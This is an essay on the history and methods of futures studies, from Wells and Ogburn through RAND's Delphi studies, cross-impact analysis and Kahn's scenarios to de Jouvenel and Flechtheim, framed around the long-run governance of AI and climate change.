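# Futures studies and the long-run governance of AI and climate change

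## What futures studies is and why long-run governance needs it

Futures studies is the organised study of what may happen, what is likely to happen and what people would like to happen, usually over decades. It took shape after the Second World War, mainly in the United States and Europe, out of military research, economic planning and social criticism. By the end of the 1960s it had its own journals and its first university courses, as Kristóf recounts in *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies* (2024). Its applied side is called foresight.

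Nobody can observe the future, so futures studies works with what exists now, such as trends, plans, fears and theories of how societies change. Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting* (1972), held that this work differs from scientific prediction in purpose but can be just as rigorous. A scientist predicts to test a model and controls whatever might spoil the test, while a futures researcher wants a model good enough to support a choice. That aim seems reasonable, but futures researchers then lose the scientist's usual way of finding out that a model is bad.

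Governance means the rules, institutions and habits through which a society steers a shared problem, whether or not a government runs them. One example is the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which countries submit new climate pledges every five years. When legislators write a rule to last, they have to guess the conditions in which it will apply. A coal plant that a ministry approves today may run for forty years, and part of its carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. Artificial intelligence may itself become unrecognisable while a rule governing it is still in force. Many people who work on AI expect it to be a transformative technology, changing the economy and society as much as steam power did during industrialisation. They also face what David Collingridge called the control dilemma: a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects, and hard to change afterwards.

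A government that declines to look ahead still makes a guess, usually that the next thirty years will resemble the last few.

### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a statement that something will happen, by a date or with a probability, which people can check later. "The world will burn less coal in 2035 than in 2025, with a probability of 80 per cent" is a forecast, because anyone can look up the answer in 2036. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* quotes a similar definition from the engineer Erich Jantsch, who in 1967 called a forecast "a probabilistic statement, on a relatively high level of confidence about the future". Plenty of statements look like forecasts but can't be checked. In 1964 two researchers at RAND, the American military think tank, used a method of repeated questioning called Delphi to ask experts about the chances and timing of various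 developments. According to Andersson (2012), in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World*, one of these was computers becoming the most significant form of intelligence, and it is hard to say what observation would show whether that had happened.

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. Writers normally offer it as one of a set and attach no probability to it. For AI, one scenario might have a single company pull far ahead of the rest, and another might have dozens of firms selling much the same product. Climate science distinguishes projections, which are based on scenarios, from predictions. The definitions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the California Public Utilities Commission reproduces in a *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms*, reserve "prediction" or "forecast" for an estimate of how the climate will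 actually evolve from a particular starting state. A "projection" is the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of emissions, so it is conditional on those emissions occurring.

The difference between a scenario and a prediction matters when someone wants to judge a scenario against events. The IPCC (2014) describes its baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policies beyond those already in force or planned, as "counterfactual constructions" and says they are not predictions. If governments then adopt further policies and emissions fall below the baseline, the baseline was not wrong. A scenario can therefore mislead readers for years without being proved wrong, if they take it for the likely course of events.

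Foresight is the organised use of thinking about the future to inform present decisions, usually in a government or firm. For example, a transport ministry might ask which coastal railway lines the sea may flood by 2060 before it decides where to rebuild. In *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios*, Voros (2001) describes foresight as widening the range of options that decision-makers can see. He treats choosing among those options and planning how to carry out the choice as separate tasks.

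Deep uncertainty exists when people cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. An insurer setting a premium against car theft faces ordinary uncertainty, since it can estimate the odds from thousands of past thefts. Economists estimating what a hotter world will cost in 2150 face deep uncertainty. They disagree about how heat damages an economy that does not exist yet, and how much weight to give the welfare of people born a century from now. More temperature data would not settle the second disagreement. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006), in *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, worry that leaders who wait for definitive predictions on such matters will be paralysed.

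### Possible, probable and preferable futures

The field's oldest scheme sorts futures into possible, probable and preferable. Norman Henchey added "plausible" in 1978, and in 1994 Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold drew the four classes as a cone that widens from the present. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, distinguishes the classes by their verbs. A possible future might happen, perhaps through knowledge nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen, given our current understanding of how the world works. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because present trends lead there. A preferable future is one somebody thinks ought to happen.

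The world's electricity in 2060 can serve as an example. It is possible that the grid will run on an energy source physicists have not yet discovered. It is plausible that it will run almost wholly on sun, wind, storage and nuclear power, because each of these works today. A much larger share of solar power than now looks probable, since that share is already rising. People disagree about which grid is preferable, with some wanting a great deal of nuclear power and others wanting none.

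The first three classes are nested, each narrower than the last, while a preferable future can lie anywhere in the cone. An idea can also change class. Voros gives the example of the Moon landing, which in 1961 was President Kennedy's preferred future but merely possible, since engineers did not yet know how to do it. They learned how during the 1960s, and the landing became plausible, then probable, and in 1969 it happened. Classifying a future is therefore a judgement that somebody makes at a certain date. Preference can also help move a future from one class to another, as the landing became probable largely because a government wanted it and paid for it.

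"Probable" is the most contested of these words. In a comment on Voros's history of the cone, John Verdon objects that probabilities make sense only when people know the full range of outcomes in advance, as with a die, and that consultants who offer managers probabilities are making them up. This goes too far for short-term, well-defined questions, where forecasters can state odds and others can check their accuracy. The objection is more convincing over forty years, because the list of outcomes is itself a guess.

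The plural "futures" reflects three premises that Voros adapts from Roy Amara, a former president of the Institute for the Future in California. The first is that the future is not predetermined. The second is that it is not predictable, and would not be even if it were predetermined, because nobody could gather precise enough information to compute it. The third is that present choices influence what happens. Voros bases the first premise on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is only remotely relevant to elections and energy prices. The plural does not really need that argument, because it depends mainly on the third premise. If a minister's decision will change the outcome, the minister most needs to know how the outcome differs from one decision to the next, and a single forecast leaves that out.

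That argument leaves open how much people can influence which future happens. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician at RAND, wrote in 1967 of many possible futures whose probabilities people could estimate and "to some extent" manipulate. Others thought the public should be invited to choose among those futures.

### Three approaches in the 1960s

The historian Elke Seefried, in *Shaping Tomorrow's World* (2024), finds three styles of thought among the field's founders. Helmer, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and the West German engineer Karl Steinbuch worked in an empirical and positivist style. They thought that data, computers and the pooled judgement of experts would let science forecast long-term change and help control it. Bertrand de Jouvenel, a French political thinker, and the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker were normative thinkers who asked what a good future would be and regarded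 looking ahead as an art. Robert Jungk and Ossip Flechtheim, both on the political left, took a critical and emancipatory approach. They wanted to free the future from the military planners and party ideologists of the Cold War and give ordinary people a part in making it. Much of the field's later history is a disagreement among the followers of these groups about the purpose of forecasting.

The boundary between the positivists and other futurists was loose. Seefried places the American sociologist Daniel Bell with the positivists, but Andersson finds that Bell had little interest in prediction for its own sake and wanted to show policymakers their alternatives. The positivists also had preferred futures. Andersson reads Helmer as treating prediction as a technology for choosing the best one.

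Even the field's name was political. Flechtheim, who had coined "futurology" in the 1940s, opened the German edition of his book on it with two definitions. A West German encyclopedia called futurology the "systematic and critical analysis of future issues", while an East German one described it as an attempt by bourgeois scientists to forecast the development of capitalism. Seefried notes that "futures research" usually implied scientific forecasting and planning, and that "futures studies" became widely accepted in the 1970s because it also included the knowledge of non-scientists.

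### Wells and Ogburn

People wanted organised foresight before any of these groups existed. In November 1932 the novelist H. G. Wells gave a BBC talk titled *Wanted: Professors of Foresight*. He asked for "whole faculties and departments of Foresight", according to *Grim Warning*, a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Dominion* (1933). His example was the motor car, which was bound to change the roads, take traffic from the railways and allow a man to commit a robbery in Devonshire overnight and have breakfast in London. He said people should have anticipated all this around 1900, but they let it surprise them and applied their remedies late.

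Wells had anticipated a good part of it. His book *Anticipations* (1901) predicted that most people would travel in independent road vehicles and that only heavy freight would go by rail. According to *The Wilson Quarterly*, Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80 per cent of the book's predictions at least partly right and 60 per cent "extremely accurate". This is weak evidence, because it is one reader's judgement made a century later. Still, the case of the car suggests that a correct prediction in a popular book does little if no institution has the job of acting on it, and Wells was asking for such an institution. He had also already decided what foresight should lead to. In the same talk, he warned of bombs that could fly to any spot on Earth and offered a single world state as the alternative to living in fear of them.

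William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, came nearer to building such an institution. His central idea was cultural lag, in which connected parts of a culture stop fitting each other because they change at different speeds. In modern times, technology usually changes first, and law, custom or government lags behind. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) describes how this idea led Ogburn to forecasting. He directed *Technological Trends and National Policy* (1937), a study for the US government that looked 10 to 25 years ahead. *Time* magazine's *Whither Technology?* put its length at 450,000 words, and Godin regards it as the first exercise in technological forecasting. Ogburn was more interested in how new machines would affect society than in which ones would appear.

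A newspaper account of the time, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, lists the 13 inventions that the committee wanted planners to study at once, including television, plastics, synthetic rubber, the automobile trailer and "tray agriculture". The committee's questions were often better than its list. It asked whether the spread of the mechanical cotton picker would send the South's surplus labour flooding into northern and western cities, and whether governments would "plan and act in time". Millions of Black Americans did leave the South between 1940 and 1970, although jobs in the cities drew them as well. The committee also proposed a permanent board to watch for new inventions and coordinate existing state and city planning bodies.

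Ogburn thought there was time for this. For 19 inventions voted the most useful of the years 1888 to 1913, the committee reported an average of 24 years from the first working model or patent to practical use, 14 more to commercial success and another 12 to important use. That makes 50 years, a lag "sufficiently slow to permit time for study and planning". The sample is weak evidence for this conclusion because it contains only successes, chosen with hindsight, and their average is a poor guide to how fast the next invention will spread. The lag also harmed people, as the committee recognised, because factories brought in fast steel machines well before workers had any right to compensation for injuries.

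### What to ask of each tradition

A method for studying the future should be judged mainly by what it can tell us about conditions decades ahead, and the record is discouraging. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, think that a long line of failed predictions, starting with the declarations that humans would never fly, has made policymakers reluctant to consider the effects of their decisions more than a few months or years ahead. A common mistake, according to the EU Institute for Security Studies in *What we got wrong*, is to focus too closely on the present and project its worries into the future. Some questions about the future are still easier to answer than others. Everyone who will be forty in 2050 is already alive and can be counted, but nobody knows how many AI systems there will be by then or what they will do. A useful method would at least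 help to distinguish these two kinds of question.

Someone also has to decide which futures count, by choosing the scenarios that a climate panel models and the dangers that an AI regulator prepares for. Many of the people who will live with the results are far away or not yet born. Andersson shows that the choice itself has consequences. Forecasts of a threatened planet helped spur the peace and environmental movements to act, which gave the forecasters some influence over what happened next.

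A rule made now has to stay useful when the forecasts behind it fail. Lempert and colleagues propose asking which actions today would be consistent with long-term interests, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. One way to keep a rule useful is to specify in advance how it can be adjusted. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a "safety valve" in climate policy, which keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. In a system of tradable permits, the government can cap the price by selling extra permits whenever the market price reaches a set level. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations, but allows the European Commission to amend that figure. Both devices have drawbacks, since the extra permits allow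 more carbon emissions and companies can lobby officials to change the threshold.

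## RAND and the attempt at a science of forecasting, 1945 to 1975

RAND grew out of US spending on military research during the Second World War, and its name is a contraction of "research and development". Andersson writes that its scientists had been trying since the war years to predict the patterns in which enemy aircraft would arrive, and that nuclear weapons made such work more urgent and harder. An air force that orders a bomber has to guess what its enemy will have ten or twenty years later. No country had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so RAND's analysts had no past cases to draw on and turned to mathematical models, computer simulations, war games and the judgement of experts.

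Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, an engineer who advised RAND, observed that much of RAND's advice concerned the distant future and depended on the adviser's picture of it. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) found almost no tested methods for forming that picture. They argued only that governments already planned schools, cities and weapons ten to fifty years ahead based on someone's intuition, so they might as well collect experts' intuitions systematically.

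Helmer (1967), in *Analysis of the Future*, made the larger claim that the social sciences were on the verge of a revolution, because they were taking over mathematical models, simulation and the organised use of expert opinion from operations research, the mathematical study of military and industrial decisions. He expected computers to give them the kind of data processing that he believed had made the atomic bomb possible. He was also glad that people in capitalist countries, many of whom had associated long-range planning with state socialism, were becoming less suspicious of it, since he believed the West could prevail over the Communist bloc only if nobody planned better than it did.

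Andersson quotes Helmer boasting in October 1967 that the new methods would make social and political problems as tractable as those of physics and chemistry. In his paper that March, Helmer had used almost the same words to describe a theory that did not yet exist. He wrote that planners could wait for this theory or make the most of expert judgement in the meantime. By that account, Delphi was a stopgap until a science of society was developed, which is easier to defend than his claim in October.

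### The Delphi procedure

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) dates the method's central idea to 1953, when he and Helmer added repeated questioning with feedback to RAND's earlier work on averaging opinions. They first used it to ask specialists how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a set amount.

Delphi was meant to avoid the faults of committees. In a meeting, the person who talks most has the most influence, even if others know more. People dislike abandoning an opinion they have stated in public, and they drift towards the majority. A Delphi organiser therefore keeps the experts apart and sends each of them the same questionnaire. The organiser then tells everyone the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (which mark off the middle half of the answers). The experts may revise their answers, but anyone still outside the middle half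 has to give a reason. The organiser circulates these reasons without names, and in the next round the experts can respond to them and revise again. The last median counts as the group's answer.

Only people with unusual answers have to explain them. Helmer saw that this led those without strong convictions to move towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answers.

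### The 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. They sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Of those who answered, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The outsiders included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, as well as Bertrand de Jouvenel.

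In the first round the science panel listed inventions and discoveries that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the replies to 49 items, including chemical control over heredity. In the second round the experts estimated the probability that each item would happen in each of a series of periods, and Gordon and Helmer calculated the year by which each expert gave it an even chance of happening. For control over heredity the median year was 1993, and the quartiles were 1982 and 2033.

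Before the third round Gordon and Helmer narrowed the item to hereditary defects. They told the panelists that they agreed the development would happen but disagreed about when, and asked anyone with a very early or very late date to explain it. The median moved to 2000. In the fourth round the experts read the minority's argument that the date would be later because doctors would have to treat the embryo, which they could not reach until someone learned to grow one outside the womb. The argument changed few minds, and the median stayed at 2000 while the range narrowed a little more.

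The median forecast for personality-control drugs fell from 2050 to 1983, even though a minority argued that research had barely begun and that public hostility would delay it.

| Item | Second round: median (quartiles) | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of personality-control drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

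The 67-year shift in the second row could reflect experts changing their minds after hearing the arguments, but Gordon and Helmer had also changed the question. They suspected that the experts had understood it in different ways, so they replaced "popular use" of such drugs with widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic ones. The experts answering also changed, as between 36 and 53 per cent of the participants on each panel answered only one of the four questionnaires. Gordon and Helmer admitted that they could only guess why the answers had moved.

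Across all the repeated questions, the quartile range typically shrank to five-eighths of its earlier width, but it was still wide. For an event that a panel expected in 2000, the average range ran from about 1988 to 2024, about as long as the time between the forecast and the expected date.

### Automation and war

The automation panel began with the question about computers becoming the most significant intelligence on Earth. Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a question that people could check, asking when there would be a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. "Comprehends" meant only that the machine could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median answer was 1995 in the third round, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025, and 1990 in the fourth, with quartiles of 1984 and 2000. When Helmer used this example to explain Delphi in 1967, he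 described a single question asked four times, with first answers ranging from 1975 to 2100. Leaving out the change of question made the answers seem to converge more neatly than they had.

The panel's median date for automation to displace a quarter of the workforce from offices and services fell between 1974 and 1979. Almost all its members thought the resulting unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, but the majority thought governments could head off the worst. The panel proposed ten counter-measures and rated each for effectiveness, desirability and likelihood. Creating new kinds of jobs ranked first, followed by retraining and vocational training. Shortening the working week by a fifth ranked in the lower half, and laws protecting household and service jobs from automation ranked last.

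The three ratings were closely correlated. Experts tended to think that the measures they liked would also work and would probably happen. Good policies may have better prospects, but wishful thinking would produce the same pattern. One respondent rejected the premise, writing that the level of technology had no relation to the level of employment. American unemployment was about 6 per cent in 1979, so if machines had displaced office workers on anything like the expected scale, most of them had found other work.

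The war panel's median forecast was a 10 per cent chance of another major war within ten years and a 25 per cent chance within 25. Andersson reports the second figure as the share of experts who called nuclear war highly probable, which is a different claim. The experts thought the most likely cause was escalation, either from a political crisis (45 per cent) or from a smaller war already under way (37 per cent), and gave a surprise attack only 7 per cent. No major war had occurred by 1989, but the forecast had left a 75 per cent chance of that, so the outcome is weak evidence about the panel's accuracy.

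Gordon and Helmer also asked how far the risk would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures each expert favoured. In the same set of answers, the panel's median estimate of the ten-year risk fell by 75 per cent, but the typical expert lowered his or her own estimate by only 25 per cent. A reader who saw only the group median would think the experts far more hopeful than they were.

One panellist objected that a published forecast might change the event. Gordon and Helmer replied with a mathematical argument. Let f(x) be the probability of an event once forecasters have announced that its probability is x. Suppose that warnings of war make governments more careful, so that f(x) = 0.40 − 0.6x. If forecasters announce 40 per cent, the true chance falls to 16 per cent, but if they announce 25 per cent, it becomes 25 per cent and the forecast is accurate. An accurate forecast of this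 kind always exists when f has no jumps, so a forecast can allow for its own effect without contradiction. In practice nobody knows f, so the proof gives forecasters little help in choosing a number.

### Cross-impact analysis

Delphi panels date each event separately, although one event may make another more or less likely. The population panel, for instance, expected food shortages to slow the fall in death rates, while the science panel expected factories to be making synthetic protein by the end of the century. In 1968 Gordon and H. Hayward published cross-impact analysis, a method for handling such connections. Experts first estimate the probability that each event will happen by some future date. They then judge, for every pair of events, whether the first would make the second more or less likely, and how strongly.

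Suppose that event A has just happened and that event B had a probability P. Rearranged, the formula of Gordon and Hayward for B's new probability P′ is:

P′ = P + sP(1 − P) if A encourages B

P′ = P − sP(1 − P) if A discourages B

where s = S × (t − a) / t

S is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1. The forecast covers t years and A happens in year a, so the earlier A happens, the more time it has to affect B. The term P(1 − P) keeps the result between 0 and 1, and makes the change largest when B was as likely to happen as not.

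Suppose experts are considering two possible events over the next 20 years. They give a 40 per cent probability to machines displacing a quarter of office workers (event A) and a 30 per cent probability to the government shortening the working week by a fifth (event B). They think A would strongly encourage B, so they set S at 0.8. A computer draws a random number to decide whether A happens. In one run, A happens in year 5, leaving 15 of the 20 years, so s is 0.8 × 15/20 = 0.6. B's probability rises to 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.70, or about 43 per cent, and the computer draws again to decide whether B happens. In runs where A does not happen, B's probability stays at 30 per cent. With many events, the computer takes them in random order and repeats the process many times. B's revised probability is the share of runs in which it happens. If the computer always decided A first in this example,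 that would be about 35 per cent.

That result is flawed because an expert who gives B a 30 per cent chance has presumably already considered office automation, so the figure is an average over futures with and without A. If B has a 43 per cent chance with A, it must have about a 22 per cent chance without A for the average to be 30. The formula leaves the chance without A at 30 per cent, so it counts A's influence twice. In 1972 Dalkey published a version that checks the experts' probabilities against one another. The method also takes a lot of work, and the science panel's 49 items would have needed 2,352 judgements of influence. Still, it requires people to state which events they think depend on others, which Delphi had never done.

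### Herman Kahn's scenarios

Herman Kahn, who worked at RAND through the 1950s, used stories to connect events. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he compared how long the United States would need to recover from wars that killed 2 million and 160 million of its people. The comparison made him notorious. In 1961 he left to help found the Hudson Institute, a think tank near New York. He also joined Daniel Bell's working group on the next 25 years of American society, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences had asked Bell to create. According to Andersson, its members included the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the political scientist Samuel Huntington, so thinking about the future had by then spread well beyond the military.

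For Kahn, a scenario was an imagined sequence of events that draws attention to causes and moments of decision. It should show step by step how a situation could come about, and what each party could do at each step to prevent it or help it along. A scenario of nuclear war might start with a riot in East Berlin. The writer would then have to say who sends troops, how the other side interprets this, and when either government could still back down, which a probability of war alone would not show.

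*The Year 2000* (1967), which Kahn wrote with Anthony Wiener, applied the approach to the whole world. They began with long-running trends, including economic growth, the accumulation of scientific knowledge, the spread of industry and the growth of cities. They extended these trends into a "surprise-free" projection and derived a "standard world" from it. They then wrote variations in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly. They did not think the surprise-free projection especially likely, because thirty-three years were very unlikely to pass without a surprise. The book also lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener thought very likely by 2000. Later reviewers judged that somewhat under half had arrived by then.

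Scenarios of this kind can be convincing even though they are hard to check. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has only an 11 per cent chance of happening, although a reader may find every step convincing. Kahn could answer that he wanted to prepare decision-makers rather than predict. That is a fair defence of his war scenarios, where a reader might spot a chance to stop the escalation. It is a weaker defence of *The Year 2000*, because the variations all start from a standard world in which present trends continue, and a reader who remembers one future from the book will probably remember that one.

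### Knowledge or conformity

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues at RAND tested Delphi on questions whose answers they could look up. University students estimated such things as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, which they did not know but could reason about. After feedback, the group's median changed on 140 questions, moving closer to the truth on 64 per cent of them and further away on the rest. Groups that answered twice without seeing one another's answers did not improve, which suggests that the feedback made the difference. However, circulating the reasons for unusual answers brought no gain in accuracy. This casts doubt on Helmer's presumption that convincing arguments had moved the forecast date of the high-IQ machine.

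Dalkey explained the improvement by observing that students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true answer is 100, the half of the group who keep their answers average 110, and the other half average 190. The group's average is 150. If the second half then move towards the group and average 160, the group's average falls to 135. It improves because the less informed people conformed, even though nobody learned more about the question. Dalkey also detected a pull towards the truth that this process could not explain, but it was much weaker than the pull of the median.

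In the first round, a narrow spread in the students' answers was a fairly good sign of a small error. After feedback, the spread shrank a great deal but the error only slightly, so Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

*Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions* (Dalkey and Brown, 1971) repeated the test with forecasts instead of telephone statistics, using political, economic and population questions about the next few months. Feedback worked rather better here, as 76 per cent of the medians that changed became more accurate. But the average error in groups using the ordinary procedure fell by only about 4 per cent. On nearly every question the error grew relative to the spread of answers, so by the last round the students' agreement again made them look more accurate than they were.

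RAND itself published the harshest attack on Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) drew on about 150 Delphi studies and judged the usual procedure by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments, including those of the American Psychological Association. He complained that organisers picked experts without a repeatable method, asked vague questions, accepted snap judgements on complicated matters and presented the resulting opinions as systematic prediction. He doubted that, in many cases, the experts did better than lay people. He thought the consensus was the product of "manipulated group suggestion", and he advised governments and companies to drop conventional Delphi until experiments had shown it to be sound.

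Much of this applies to the 1964 study. Gordon and Helmer conceded that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that feedback put mild, anonymous social pressure on the experts. RAND had also struggled to identify the best experts. Helmer had reported that business professors who rated themselves most competent on an economic index forecast it better than the whole group about two times in three, but when Dalkey selected students by their self-ratings, the selected group never beat the full group.

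Sackman's most serious point was that nobody can trust Delphi forecasts until someone has compared them with outcomes. Helmer and Dalkey had done this only for forecasts by students and one group of business professors, looking at most about a year ahead. But Sackman's general verdict goes further than his evidence. He acknowledged that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable, and he did not compare Delphi with other forecasting methods.

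Gordon and Helmer had anticipated that last issue ten years earlier, arguing that planners who reject Delphi will still use somebody's intuition and that most of the objections apply even more strongly to a committee or a lone adviser. In 1975 Peter Goldschmidt replied to Sackman that many Delphi studies were indeed poor but that this did not condemn the method. Joseph Coates, in *In Defense of Delphi*, called it a method of last resort for problems that nobody can model, and valued it more for bringing out the issues than for producing a reliable consensus. His defence is sensible but concedes a lot, because Delphi had become famous for its median dates.

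Later experiments have been more favorable to Delphi than Sackman was. When Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999, Delphi groups had beaten a simple average of first answers in twelve studies and lost in two. Most of these studies again used students and questions whose answers were known or soon would be. The results give some reason to prefer the last-round median to the first, at least for questions of this kind, but they don't show that the last-round range measures a panel's uncertainty. The spread of answers before the experts saw one another's is a better measure, including for the panels that now answer questions about AI.

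## European alternatives to prediction, 1957 to 1975

While RAND was asking experts what would happen and when, several Europeans argued that planners should not start with predictions. Some thought decision-makers should begin with the future they wanted. Others objected that most forecasters worked for armies and governments. These critics agreed on little beyond rejecting prediction as a starting point, and some of them depended on American money.

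### Gaston Berger and prospective

Gaston Berger was a philosopher who had managed a fertiliser factory before the war and ran French higher education in the 1950s. In 1957 he founded the Centre de prospective, where business leaders, officials and scholars met to discuss the consequences of technical progress. According to Andersson, Berger thought change had become so fast that society needed to light up the road ahead to avoid crashing.

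Berger observed that officials usually decide by precedent, by analogy or by extending a trend. All three methods assume that the future will resemble the past, which he thought was less and less true. He presented prospective as an attitude more than a technique. In his 1958 essay, he asked people to look far ahead, look widely, analyse in depth, take risks and keep human beings in mind. A ministry that extends trends would estimate the number of cars in 1975 and build enough lanes for them. If it adopted prospective, it would first ask what kind of towns people should be living in by then, and would treat the number of cars as partly its own choice.

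This is good advice for a planner who knows what he wants, but it doesn't settle whose wishes count. Berger relied on an elite of "men of decision", mainly managers and engineers. Andersson's *The Future of the World* (2018) traces this elitism to French technocrats of the 1930s and, through a colleague of Berger's, to a wartime foundation run by the eugenicist Alexis Carrel. The connection is real, but it is weaker evidence about Berger himself, who had been in the Resistance and whose ideas Andersson distinguishes from his colleague's. Berger died in a car crash in 1960. From 1965 the French state planning commission took up prospective as a form of long-term planning.

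### De Jouvenel's art of conjecture

Bertrand de Jouvenel had reason to be cautious about predicting the future. The magazine Farsight recounts that in 1936 he published a credulous interview with Hitler a week before German troops marched into the Rhineland. He had moved in French fascist circles, but by the mid-1950s he was a pro-American liberal. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, paid for his project Futuribles, whose name joins the French words for "futures" and "possible". The foundation wanted studies of how democracy would develop in Europe and the poorer countries, but de Jouvenel became more interested in how anyone could reason about the future at all.

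De Jouvenel's *The Art of Conjecture* (1964) starts from a difference between past and future. A statement about the past is true or false, and people can hope to find out which. The future consists of possibilities, so there is nothing yet to know. But people can affect only the future, and every decision relies on some picture of it. A minister who never examines that picture may be relying on something very improbable. In *Science politique et tâches de prévision* (1965), de Jouvenel therefore called foresight a moral obligation for anyone who takes part in public decisions.

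De Jouvenel thought the study of the future had to begin with imagination. A gambler can assign probabilities to the throws of a die because he already knows the possible outcomes. In politics, people must first work out what could develop from present conditions. Only then can they argue about which outcomes are likely and which they should try to bring about. De Jouvenel called this conjecture. In *Futuribles*, a paper for RAND, de Jouvenel (1965) held that there could be no science of the future but that there were rigorous ways of thinking about it.

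One of de Jouvenel's examples was Heinrich Brüning, who became German chancellor in March 1930, when three million people were out of work. Financial experts told Brüning that the budget deficit was the urgent problem, so he cut spending and raised taxes. Two years later six million were unemployed, and the Nazis soon had 230 seats in parliament, up from 12 when he took office. De Jouvenel imagined a political scientist warning Brüning in April 1930 that unemployment was the greater danger. His other example was France between the wars, which promised to defend Poland and Czechoslovakia but built an army that could only defend France.

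De Jouvenel chose both cases knowing how they had ended. He is more convincing about the army because he had pointed out the contradiction in print in April 1939, less than five months before Germany invaded Poland. He asked only that political scientists be wrong less often than the average politician, though he had no evidence that they were. He also suspected that they expected too much calm. The men who made Hitler chancellor apparently trusted a rule that the cabinet decided by majority, since only two other ministers belonged to Hitler's party.

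### The surmising forum

De Jouvenel wanted an institution, the "surmising forum", in which experts from different fields would compare their conjectures, look for contradictions, and point out what the others had left out. For example, a specialist in foreign trade might expect that the country will have to slow the rise in its costs. Some economists might propose letting unemployment rise, and others limiting wages. A political scientist might reply that unemployment would be dangerous and that the unions would never accept the limits, and ask whether a flexible exchange rate would work instead.

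The forum also had a constitutional purpose. A party in power can easily present its programme as required by "the needs of our time", and its opponents will struggle to answer without conjectures of their own. In a paper he gave at RAND in November 1964, de Jouvenel considered a public agency for the forum, with its independence guaranteed by the constitution, but he preferred a free market of independent institutes. Andersson calls the proposal a sales pitch for Futuribles.

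The public agency seems the better answer to the problem he described. In a market, a government can usually buy more forecasts than its opponents can. Futuribles depended heavily on one funder, the Ford Foundation, which did not renew its grant when it ran out in 1967. A public agency would have its own problems, since someone in government would have to appoint its members and set its budget.

Andersson also argues that readers have mistaken the book for a defence of pluralism. She finds that de Jouvenel's drafts show a longing for order and a fear of sudden movements by the masses. Her evidence about his motives is strong, but those motives do not affect the case for making a government defend its assumptions against rival experts. The forum's more serious limitation is that only experts would have spoken in it.

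### Flechtheim's futurology

Ossip Flechtheim, a Marxist political scientist who had fled the Nazis, was working in the United States when he coined "futurology". Wirth writes in *Konjektur* (2016) that de Jouvenel offered "futuribles" as an alternative to it. In *Futurology* (1972), an essay that goes back to the 1940s, Flechtheim left readers to decide whether the new field was a science or only "prescientific".

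Flechtheim borrowed the philosopher Bertrand Russell's distinction between mathematical probability and "degree of credibility". The first concerns large classes of similar cases, such as deaths among an insurer's customers. The second is how strongly a rational person would believe a single claim on the evidence. He thought a futurologist could say which changes in the US Supreme Court's policies were more or less probable, but could not calculate the odds of a particular ruling ten years ahead.

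To illustrate credibility, Flechtheim compared two successful predictions. A generation before 1914, Friedrich Engels foresaw a long trench war on two fronts, with stalemate in the west and revolution in Russia. In 1933, H. G. Wells predicted a war arising from a German-Polish quarrel over Danzig, and his date was only a few months out. Flechtheim credited Engels with sound reasoning and suspected that Wells had been lucky. He may have been right, but he was judging after both wars had begun, and two successes cannot show which method is better without a list of each man's failures.

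Flechtheim was at first closer to Helmer than his later reputation suggests, since he thought society became more predictable as governments planned more of it. By 1968, when he was teaching in West Berlin, he was attacking forecasters as conservatives who merely extended destructive trends such as the arms race. He now wanted futurology to include utopias, so that people could compare the future they were heading toward with others they might want.

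### The charge against the forecasters

Robert Jungk, a journalist and another refugee from the Nazis, had been making a similar complaint since 1952, when his book *Tomorrow Is Already Here* portrayed Americans as surrendering their decisions to RAND's computer. In the 1960s he and Johan Galtung, the Norwegian founder of peace research, created the organisation Mankind 2000. According to a text in its 1969 volume, quoted by Andersson, governments, armed forces and large companies ordered and paid for four fifths or more of futures work. The text warned that whoever has insight into the future also controls some of the present. It added that rich countries were defining the future for everyone, while poor countries seemed to accept that theirs was to catch up.

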